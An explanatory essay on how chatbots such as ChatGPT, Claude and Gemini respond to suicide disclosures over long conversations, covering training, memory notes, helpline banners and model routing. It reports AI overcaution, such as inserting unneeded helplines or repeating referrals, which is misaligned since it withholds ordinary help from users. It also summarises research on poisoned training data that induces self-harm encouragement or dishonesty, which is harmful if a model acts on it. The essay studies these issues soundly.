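OpenAI publishes safety reports, called system cards, with new models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) appeared nine days before the announcement and covers the same model without system-level safeguards. On a set of hard self-harm conversations drawn from real use, 87.8% of the model's replies complied with company policy, against 88.4% for the previous Instant model, a difference well within chance. In longer conversations with simulated users, where OpenAI checked every reply and not just the last, it again found the two models largely comparable.

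That is hard to reconcile with improvements of 39% and 52%. The tests probably measure different things. The system card reports whether the model avoids forbidden replies in difficult conversations generally, while the announcement focuses on cases where earlier context changes the meaning of a later request. Much of the gain may also come from the notes, and little from the underlying model. If so, the protection depends on a note existing and would end when the note expires.

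The voice models that OpenAI released in July can respond to danger while a person is still talking. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system monitors both the user's speech and the model's, and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show crisis resources on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. On hard self-harm examples from real users, the larger model's score rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The card describes the safeguards as designed to match those for text, but it doesn't mention safety summaries, so it is unclear whether a disclosure in a text chat would affect a later voice call.

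In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described tests much closer to the problem of the books. The tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also ran them with "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from separate conversations and is probably the safety summaries or their successor. It reports significant gains for Astra on every set of tests. But the tests imitate high-risk situations, so they can't show how often the safeguard makes ChatGPT wary of someone who really is moving house.

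Outside testing has been less encouraging about what happens after detection. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. ChatGPT may still have recognised the danger, because alerting a parent is a bigger step than making a private note and the company may set a higher bar for it. New accounts also give a system little history to connect. But if explicit statements don't reliably lead to an alert, families can't count on one when a teenager only hints at danger.

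### The privacy cost of remembering

A record that someone has talked about suicide is among the most sensitive information a company can hold about them. It could leak, a court could demand it, or an employee could read it. Many people tell a chatbot such things because they expect no consequences. If they learn that the company keeps a record, some will say less, leaving the system fewer warning signs to detect.

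When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from the account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons. This policy appears on a page about a court order in the company's dispute with The New York Times, and such orders mean a company can't fully promise what will happen to stored conversations. The announcement of safety summaries doesn't explain whether deleting a chat also deletes its summary, or whether users can read and correct their summaries. Being able to correct them would be useful, given their factuality score of 4.34.

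It may be possible to link conversations without giving staff access to them. In August 2026 OpenAI described Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers who don't allow the company to retain their data. OpenAI's existing safeguards for these customers judge each exchange separately, while the new system looks for patterns across related exchanges. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or hold the encryption keys, and OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, not the underlying text. The company was testing the system with early customers. It is meant to catch misuse, not to support people in distress, but a similar design could let a phone or laptop hold the record of a disclosure and pass on only a warning.

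Storing only a risk score, such as 0.7, protects privacy better than storing a sentence about wanting to die. But the agent can't tell from the score whether the danger was last night or twenty years ago, or whether it was the user or a brother who was at risk. Separating past from present risk requires more detail. A reasonable compromise might be a dated note of one or two facts that the user can see and that expires after a fixed, published period.

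Benchmarks give little help in choosing that compromise. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on eight aspects of trustworthiness in mental health, including privacy and crisis identification, and none did well on all eight. But it scored privacy and crisis identification separately. A test of the trade-off between them would have to vary how much a system remembers and measure both the warnings it catches and the harm it does to people who never needed monitoring.

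Asking permission is the other obvious safeguard. The agent could say, "Would it be all right if I kept this in mind the next time we talk?" Some of the people at greatest risk would say no, just as they decline the helpline, and a company may decide to keep a short-lived note anyway. If it does, it should at least tell them. A user who discovers a secret record when the chatbot answers a question about books by asking about suicide has good reason not to confide in it again.

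## Training the behaviour into the model

A stored note about an earlier disclosure helps only if the model that reads it has already learned how to respond, so OpenAI also had to train ChatGPT to use its safety summaries. Within a single evening, too, training largely determines whether the agent stops offering the helpline after "no thanks", jokes about plague doctors ten minutes later, or asks about the books.

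### From written policy to learned behaviour

Developers start with a written description of good and bad conduct. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI mapped the possible harms, measured them in tests and in real traffic, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. It then retrained the model and measured again. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies or advised on the approach.

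Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. The scorer is often another model, called a reward model. Anthropic defines a good reply about suicide partly from real people's feedback and partly from data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's ideal character. It also gives its training team advice from ThroughLine, which runs a directory of crisis services. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company wants Claude to give nuanced replies in these conversations, not refuse to engage completely.

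OpenAI's update produced large gains on the company's own tests. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders found that the new model complied with the policy 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI picks cases that are difficult for its current models, so the later GPT-5.5 Instant's slightly lower score doesn't mean the models got worse.

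The automated scores measure how well a model has learned OpenAI's policy. They can't measure whether the policy is right, and even clinicians often disagree about that. If the policy says little about the hour after a crisis response, a model could comply with it almost perfectly and still handle that hour badly.

### Safe completions

For years, developers mostly trained models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 to replace this approach. A safe completion answers as much of the request as the safety policy allows. The test is whether the reply is safe, rather than whether the user's intent seems innocent, as it was under the older approach.

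To make the training examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. Another model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains a new model on the original request, the reasoning and the answer. The new model therefore learns to apply the policy without being given its text during a conversation. It learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative.

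In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so a reply earns 0 if it is completely unsafe or of no use to anyone. Averaging the scores would give a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe reply 0.5. A minor breach of the policy lowers the score less than a severe one. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in some other way.

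Suppose the user in the invented conversation has declined the helpline and now asks what a long siege was like for the people inside the castle. With invented scores, three possible replies might compare like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account, with graphic detail about how people died | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Full account without that detail | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
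| The helpline number again and nothing about sieges | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

With these scores, training would favour a partial step-down, in which the agent discusses the siege properly but leaves out a few details. But whether the agent learns to step down depends partly on how the scorer treats indirect helpfulness. If the scorer gave the last reply 0.9 for helpfulness because another referral was best for the user's wellbeing, the model would learn to repeat the referral for as long as the user kept asking about castles.

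The reward also applies to one reply at a time. A scorer given the earlier conversation can take the disclosure into account, but not whether the user later called someone or closed the window. A developer could instead score whole conversations with simulated users, though this would cost more and the simulated users would have to react realistically.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT's traffic. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and GPT-5 with the older o3. Safe completions made replies more helpful, made the remaining failures less severe, and improved safety on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. More than half of the requests concerned wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues also list erotic content, hate speech and private data as topics, but not suicide, so the results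 are only indirect evidence about it.

One rule from that work would be harmful if copied into a crisis policy. Under that rule, the model should disengage with a polite refusal when a user clearly states an intention to hurt others, even if the information requested is general, but someone who states an intention to hurt themselves needs the agent to keep talking. By May 2026 OpenAI was applying safe completions to suicide and self-harm too, training ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request, calm the situation and guide the user towards support.

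*ALTSTEER (2026)* describes safe completions as part of a wider move away from bare refusals, which earlier research found to be shallow and brittle. Its method adjusts a model's internal activity as the model writes, so that a refusal comes with an explanation and a constructive alternative. That could soften the tone of a refusal, but it would not determine when the agent should stop being cautious.

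### Stepping down without a timer

The tracking rule in the previous section kept a caution score and ended protective mode when the score fell below 0.3. A trained model on its own has no such score. It generates the kind of reply that training has made likely given the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If training has taught it to respond gently for a while after a disclosure and then relax, it will do so without any record of being in protective mode.

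Training lets the model adjust how quickly it returns to normal conversation. Suppose that after three questions about castles the user writes, "My sister's just come over, I feel a bit silly about earlier." A trained model can then become much less cautious and perhaps say there is nothing to feel silly about. If the user's questions get shorter and bleaker instead, it can stay careful for longer. A rule that only reduces caution by a fifth each turn treats the two conversations much the same, unless its classifier detects the difference.

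In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 stepped down only partially. It dropped the referral after "no thanks" but often brought it back during the history questions. This behaviour probably came from training, because the researchers gave the models no system prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company intended it.

The same flexibility makes the return hard to inspect. An engineer can work out from the tracking rule that the agent leaves protective mode on the fifth quiet turn, but can only find out when a trained model does so by testing it. A developer could place the remark about the books 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 turns after the disclosure, run each version 50 times, and count how often the model asks about it. If the share fell from 90% at ten turns to 30% at twenty, the model would in effect have a time limit that nobody wrote. The developer would then have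 to repeat the test with other topics and remarks, since a model that asks about the books in a chat about monasteries might not do so in a chat about tax.

Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and reading it would help. If the earlier disclosure appears in the reasoning when the user brings up the books, the model has probably connected the two, though the disclosure may have influenced the wording even if it doesn't appear there. Users can't check, because OpenAI shows them at most a summary.

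Trained behaviour is also harder to correct. A developer who thinks five turns is too short can change one number in a rule, but with a trained model they have to add examples or adjust the scorer, retrain, and hope nothing else changes. Behaviour can also change unintentionally, which might be why newer versions in the audit persisted less with referrals.

### What the developers' policies say about afterwards

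OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, gives the rule against encouraging self-harm the highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override it. The rule also covers indirect signs of risk. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary item that could be dangerous in context. The model should respond to the distress instead of naming a shop. The remark about the books, following the wish not to wake up, is similar, although OpenAI requires the context to "strongly" suggest a credible risk.

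A separate part of the document covers mental health conversations more generally. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid judgement and encourage further support where appropriate. It "should never change or quit the conversation", and OpenAI marks as wrong a reply that tries to steer a suicidal user towards another topic. This rule bars the agent from leaving but doesn't specify what it should do when the user changes the subject. Neither part of the document gives a rule for when added caution should end. Every example in the two parts consists of one message and one reply, so none shows how the model should respond if the user declines the helpline.

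OpenAI's rule about conflicting instructions is more relevant. If the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, using common sense and cues such as the time between messages. The rule wasn't written for crises, but it is a reasonable starting point for step-down. The model can use the time between messages only if the product provides it.

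The levels of authority also suggest a partial step-down. Users can explicitly override the general guidance on mental health conversations, but not the rule on self-harm. On one reading, a user who writes "please stop asking how I feel" can end the check-ins and have a normal talk about castles, but can't get dangerous details the same way. While a credible risk remains, the model should still convey that help exists. This is an inference from the document's structure, and OpenAI cautioned in the same edition that its released models did not yet fully follow the document.

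That edition dates from October 2025, and OpenAI published a new one on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new arrangement around five values, made because the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a person intends. That subsection is directly relevant to the books, though it gives guidance on understanding people and doesn't set a schedule for relaxing.

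The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new edition with an older one and found them broadly similar. Under the new guidance on context, as summarised in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and should use that knowledge silently or naturally where possible. This is usually polite, but silent adjustment after a crisis response puzzled one user interviewed by Tang and colleagues. She couldn't tell whether something she had said had changed the agent's manner.

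The new edition also warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually want as a decision the user has already made. An agent may well predict that someone who disclosed a wish to die will later be glad to have talked about it. Under this principle, the agent can offer to talk, but it shouldn't keep the conversation on the disclosure after the user has asked about castles.

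OpenAI has added separate principles and safeguards for users under 18 that call for extra care with self-harm, suicide and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The agent might therefore take longer to return to normal conversation when a teenager, rather than an adult, asks it to forget what they said earlier.

Anthropic relies more on character than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. A model trained towards a caring character may handle unforeseen situations better, such as a user laughing off their disclosure. But outsiders have less to check its behaviour against, because two caring people could reasonably disagree about whether to mention the helpline again. Anthropic's published crisis protocol doesn't settle that question either.

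### Anthropic's tests of longer conversations

In December 2025 Anthropic published results for several Claude models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without Claude's system prompt to measure the models' underlying tendencies. The figures are percentages of appropriate responses.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 98.6 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
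| Multi-turn conversations | 86 | 78 | 56 |
| Continuing a real conversation from an older model | 91 | 73 | 36 |

The three models score almost the same on single messages, but over several turns the older Opus 4.1 falls 30 points behind Opus 4.5. A developer who tested only the first reply would have missed nearly all of that difference. A user would have encountered it later in the conversation, after already sharing something difficult.

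The multi-turn test checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. The 14% of scenarios that Opus 4.5 failed could therefore include some where it was too cautious and others where it wasn't cautious enough. Anthropic doesn't report the split, which would be the most useful number for a designer choosing between a longer and a shorter protective mode.

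The last test uses a technique called prefilling. Anthropic took real conversations in which users expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which they had shared through its feedback button, and had a newer model continue them from the middle. Many of the earlier replies came from older models that sometimes handled these subjects poorly. The newer model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so a conversation that has started badly is hard to correct.

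In the invented conversation, this would be like handing the chat to Opus 4.5 just after another model had congratulated the user on their generosity with the books. Opus 4.5 would have to go back and ask about the books despite the earlier congratulations. An agent that has stepped down too soon needs to do something similar. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

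Opus 4.5 did better on this test than on the supposedly easier multi-turn test, but the two use different conversations, so their scores aren't comparable. People who press a feedback button may also differ from other users. The test also doesn't measure the opposite correction, in which the previous model has repeated the helpline nine times and the new model has to let the conversation become normal again.

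A model that corrects one kind of mistake won't necessarily correct another. Anthropic ran a similar prefilling test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, against 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Some of these conversations may not have needed correcting, since Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad replies. Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. An agent returning to its ordinary persona faces much the same trade-off, because the warmth that makes the return pleasant could also make the agent too ready to accept "I'm fine".

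Anthropic has since released several newer models. In more than 50,000 simulated conversations with models released up to July 2026, Transluce found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. This weakness matters when the user changes the subject. If a user who was asking about castles starts writing a story about a knight who no longer wants to live, a model that has mostly learned to recognise plain statements may treat the request as ordinary fiction.

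### Why training weakens in long chats

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer its training should have prevented.

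A very long conversation can exceed what the model is able to read, and the product then cuts some of the text. The 2025 Model Spec describes a scheme that keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and notes that the user may not know what was removed. If the disclosure is cut, no amount of training will let the model take it into account. A summary or a pinned message could prevent this.

Anthropic's prefilling results suggest another reason: a model tends to continue in the manner of its earlier replies. After an hour of cheerful answers about castles, another cheerful answer fits the pattern better than a sudden question about suicide. OpenAI instructs its models not to let their previous messages change how they interpret higher-level rules, but the instruction alone doesn't ensure that they follow it.

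Long conversations would also contain more failures even if replies did not become less safe over time. If each reply independently had a 99% chance of being safe, a conversation of 50 replies would have a 61% chance of containing no unsafe reply. At 99.9% per reply, the chance would be 95%. This arithmetic is rough because real failures tend to cluster, but it shows why a good score on single replies is only limited reassurance for someone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

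By October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations, on a new test built from realistic situations likely to cause failures. It published a chart for conversations in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Withholding instructions is the most important behaviour to get right, but it is also one of the easier ones to define. A model could withhold them for 100 turns and still overlook the books. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to replies, and failures are independent, only about 36% of 20-reply conversations would have no failures.

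### Side effects of safety training

Training can also make a model cautious in the wrong places. The April 2026 paper on clinical harm cites safety training as the reason models inserted crisis lines into trauma therapy. A model that has learned to associate talk of death with a helpline may also offer one to someone who asks about the Black Death an hour after a disclosure.

Some models rarely made this mistake, so it is largely avoidable. Safe completions should also help, because a reply that abandons the user's task scores lower on direct helpfulness. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, but a test of refusals alone wouldn't detect a model that answers the question and then adds an unnecessary helpline. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes a related gap, which is that most earlier evaluations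 focused on emergencies. Its new benchmark, which more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop, also covers ordinary mental health conversations.

Ordinary training data can also change how a model behaves in a crisis. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for small sets of normal-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour on a different subject. One of their eight target behaviours was encouraging self-harm unprompted. Of the 80 messages they used to test for it, 56 expressed ordinary distress, such as loneliness or guilt, without mentioning self-harm. The researchers didn't set out to test whether crisis training affects unrelated replies, so their work neither confirms nor refutes that worry.

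Each set had about 150 examples, and the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one set at a time. They ended up with 6,575 sets that each raised one of the behaviours above its normal rate, including hundreds for each behaviour. Of these sets, 72% had a similar effect on all five other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Another target behaviour was acting distressed under criticism. After training on one set of everyday questions, a model responded to criticism with repeated apologies, which probably wouldn't help a user already annoyed by an unwanted safety message.

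Twenty-one machine-learning researchers looked at the training examples and predicted which behaviour the examples would produce. They were right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same sets, so developers could use a strong model to screen new data.

These experiments don't show how often such accidents happen in practice. The researchers deliberately searched for harmful datasets, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. Commercial models also learn from far larger and more varied data. But Ye and colleagues cite one case in which data meant to teach business skills made a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest, and Anthropic learned of it only after release. A company that retrains its model to write better spreadsheets should therefore rerun its crisis tests, including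 the turns after the user has declined help and changed the subject.

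## Separate classifiers that show a notice or switch the model

Retraining a model can change its behaviour in unintended ways. A developer can avoid that risk by using a separate classifier to trigger a helpline notice or a switch to a different model. Engineers can then adjust what triggers the intervention, or how long it lasts, without changing the model that normally writes the replies.

### How a notice appears

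The best-described example is Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI and the subject of *Beyond Simulations*. Two systems handle risk at the same time. The conversational model replies to the user's message, sometimes with a helpline number, while a classifier checks the user's text in two stages. A fast model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then removes false alarms. If the second stage confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and direct ways to reach a person.

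The classifier has no access to the conversational model's replies, and it alone decides whether the banner appears. Someone who mentions having been suicidal ten years ago might therefore see a banner next to a calm reply that continues the conversation. Slingshot's researchers consider this an advantage, because the model doesn't have to recite a crisis script for the user to see a phone number.

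In the invented conversation, the banner could show the referral number while the model responded to the user's wish not to wake up. When the user said they would rather not call anyone, the model could ask about tonight or talk about castles, because the number would already be on the screen. But a model that isn't told about the banner can't explain it, so a user who asks "Why did you show me that?" may get a confusing answer.

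After Ash's classifier confirms a risk, the app monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first, then returns to normal monitoring. That period would cover the discussion of castles and perhaps food, but probably not monastery libraries. The classifier keeps checking the user's messages throughout, so the remark about the books could still trigger a new banner if the classifier recognised it as a sign of risk.

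### Two hours, or the rest of the conversation

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude triggers the notice. The notice can offer helplines or a short safety plan, which takes about five minutes to write with a tool from the nonprofit Koko. The user can dismiss the notice, and once it has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. The helpline directory and the safety plan remain available on their own websites, but the user has to find them.

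Anthropic would rather show the notice to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. The two-hour gap limits how annoying this is. Anthropic also says that using the resources doesn't affect a person's account, which may reassure people who worry about being reported.

Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, announced a "one-touch" panel in Gemini for conversations that suggest a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. The panel lets the user chat with, call or text a hotline, or visit its website. Once it has been activated, the option to contact the hotline stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google has a second panel, headed "Help is available", for conversations in which someone may need mental health information, but does not say that this one stays visible.

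According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT shows similar messages, including one that reads "Just checking in". OpenAI hasn't published how long these messages stay or how soon they can return.

Suppose that both Claude and Gemini show their crisis notice after the opening wish, and the user carries on talking. The published rules then work out as follows:

| When risk returns | Claude | Gemini |
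|---|---|---|
| After 20 minutes, in the same chat | No new notice, because two hours haven't passed | The crisis option is still on the screen, even if the system overlooks the new remark |
| After three hours, in a new chat | A notice can appear again, but only if the classifier flags something | The old option ended with the old chat, and a new one needs a new detection |

At twenty minutes, everything in Claude's case depends on the reply. The notice is also absent for much of the time when danger may be growing. In the study by Coppersmith and colleagues, intent peaked two to three hours after a rise in the desire to die. But this user has already seen the notice and said no, so showing it again would add little, and a question about the books would be more useful.

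Claude can still give resources in its own words during those two hours. However, in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 usually dropped the referral for a while after the user first declined it. If it does the same in the app, the user could go for a while without a referral from either the notice or the model. Each behavior is reasonable alone, but no published test covers the two together.

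Gemini avoids that gap because its helpline button stays on the screen whether or not anyone notices the remark. But a button that has been there through twenty minutes of conversation about castles doesn't show the user that the remark about the books was understood. The model still has to ask about it, which Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely did in the audit. A user could therefore see the helpline both on the screen and in the reply without being asked about what they had just revealed.

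If the user opens a new chat three hours later, both systems have to detect the risk again. A plain statement of suicidal intent would probably trigger either notice again. The remark about the books probably wouldn't, unless the classifier could use the earlier chat. For indirect signs like this, whether the classifier has access to the earlier chat matters more than how much time has passed.

The timing would matter more if the user opened a new chat after only twenty minutes, because Gemini's option would be gone. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its two hours apply to one chat or to the whole account. If they apply to the account, and there is no exception for greater danger, even a clear statement of intent in the new chat would not trigger a second notice. An exception would be easy to defend, since a second notice is much less of a nuisance when the user has moved from a passive wish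 to a plan than when they have only repeated the wish.

### The banner that ran apart from the model

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* identifies only one earlier study of a safety mechanism that ran during live conversations on a mental health platform, *Beyond Simulations*. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. A language model judge read each conversation four times and flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed.

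| Number of conversations | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation for review. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers raised the threshold to three in four. The fall from 576 flags to 224 therefore does not mean that users were safer in December.

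MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) also reports that the classifier caught 456 of the 800 flagged conversations. Clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 344 it didn't catch, which leaves 80 that it missed. If all 456 catches were genuine, the classifier caught 85% of the flagged conversations that involved real risk. Clinicians didn't check those 456, so the true share could be lower.

The banner alone would have left at least 80 people without crisis resources. The conversational model provided them in all but three of those cases. One user had written an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end of a session. Another had promised to contact a person but got no hotline number. The third had felt an urge to self-injure that passed during the conversation, and had received crisis resources a week earlier. The researchers counted all three as failures, although it's debatable whether the third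 user needed another referral.

In one conversation that illustrates renewed risk, a user explained a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours showed how serious they were. Later the user wrote only in the code. The classifier didn't flag the new messages because they contained nothing explicit, but the conversational model interpreted them using the earlier explanation and offered crisis resources. The remark about the books poses much the same problem.

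Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations, without seeing the classifier's or the judge's results, to look for cases that both had missed. They found risk in six, and the model had given crisis resources in all six. From this the researchers calculated that failures affect at most about 0.50% of all conversations. That estimate is separate from the three known failures, which make up 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged.

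The upper limit of 0.50% offers limited reassurance because 99% of the conversations in the random sample contained no risk to miss. Among people at risk, six successes out of six cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 46%. Four of the study's six authors also work for Slingshot. People who agree to share their conversations may also trust the product more than others do.

The most useful result for designers is that the two systems made different mistakes. This supports showing a notice alongside a well-trained model, but gives little support to adding one to a model that handles crises badly. The study tested a specialised product, so a general-purpose chatbot might be worse at handling the cases the classifier misses.

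### Sending the message to another model

A router goes further than a notice because it changes which model writes the reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found that they applied safety guidelines more consistently.

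By the end of the month, users had noticed the change. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said the system sent messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The system routed each message separately, and each switch was temporary.

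OpenAI soon changed which model received these messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October and reported that it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. Such messages from users of non-reasoning models would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes this routing as covering "sensitive parts of conversations".

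A router that chooses a model for each message steps down automatically. It sends the opening wish to the safer model. The question about castles looks harmless, so it goes to the ordinary model without anyone having to decide that the danger has passed. The router then chooses again for the remark about the books. OpenAI had said that its router took the context of the conversation into account, so it might have connected this remark with the earlier wish. If it didn't, the ordinary model would have to do so.

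### What the ordinary model sees afterwards

The ordinary model usually has the information to do that. Standard chat software resends the earlier messages to the model each time the user writes, so the returning model can read both the disclosure and the safer model's answer, unless the chat is so long that the software has cut them. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what it passed from one model to the other, and it may well have left out the safer model's hidden reasoning. In that case, if the safer model had concluded that the user was playing down the danger but hadn't included this in its reply, the ordinary model would have to work it out again.

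The tone may still change abruptly, because the developers trained the two models differently. Suppose a user has spent weeks talking to a chatty, affectionate model. They disclose a wish to die and get a measured reply in another voice. They then ask about castles, and the chatty voice returns as if nothing had happened. The user sees one companion whose manner has changed twice in three messages. The second change may be smaller if the safer model's careful reply influences the original model's next one.

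If a user alternates between talking about castles and talking about their bad week, the classifier could also switch them back and forth between models. Two thresholds, as in the earlier tracking rule, would make the agent's voice more consistent, but the safer model would then need to be good at discussing castles too.

### Why users objected

Many of the complaints were that users weren't told when the model was switched. The news site The Decoder reported that users learned of a switch only if they asked, and that some found this patronising. Critics also felt that OpenAI was not clearly separating protections for children from restrictions on everyone. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of paying customers who had picked one model and got answers from another. The dispute came soon after the launch of GPT-5, which users attached to the older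 GPT-4o had called cold.

The router's scope was also unclear. OpenAI had first written about acute distress, but Turley's statement covered emotional topics in general. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be before the model changed.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user called Lex (2025) examined technical data from 48 ChatGPT exchanges, which showed the model that produced each reply. The user's chosen model answered a plain request to condense the last reply. A similar request that began with praise and the chatbot's pet name went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Lex concluded that the router restricted affection rather than responding to distress.

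Forty-eight exchanges are far from enough to prove that. They came from one user's tests, and the two requests appeared at different points in the conversation, so something else could have caused the switch. Other users reported similar results, according to The Decoder, but their reports don't show how often it happened. The analysis is still worth following up, because a router that reacted to harmless affection would be over-escalating with people who were in no danger.

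Turley promised that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. That helps only people who already suspect a switch, and someone who has just disclosed a wish to die is unlikely to ask. The answer could also mislead, because the question is a new message and the router might send it to the ordinary model. That model would correctly give its own name, and the user would conclude that no switch had taken place.

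A small label on the reply would explain the change of voice, but it would also tell the user that the system had judged their message to be sensitive. Some people would find that embarrassing, especially if the judgment was wrong. But an unexplained change can also make them wonder whether their message was judged sensitive. A neutral label such as "Another model wrote this reply", with a short explanation for anyone who taps it, seems the better choice.

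### Whether the router still operates

OpenAI removed part of the system within months. In a release note of 11 December 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, it announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, who would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that this also ended the forwarding of messages that showed distress, and that OpenAI pointed to the new model's safety scores. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

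On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking. Many of the protesters had wanted to keep GPT-4o, and the other two were the named models the router had been sending them to. When OpenAI described its safeguards for sensitive conversations in May, it wrote about better training and safety summaries and didn't mention routing.

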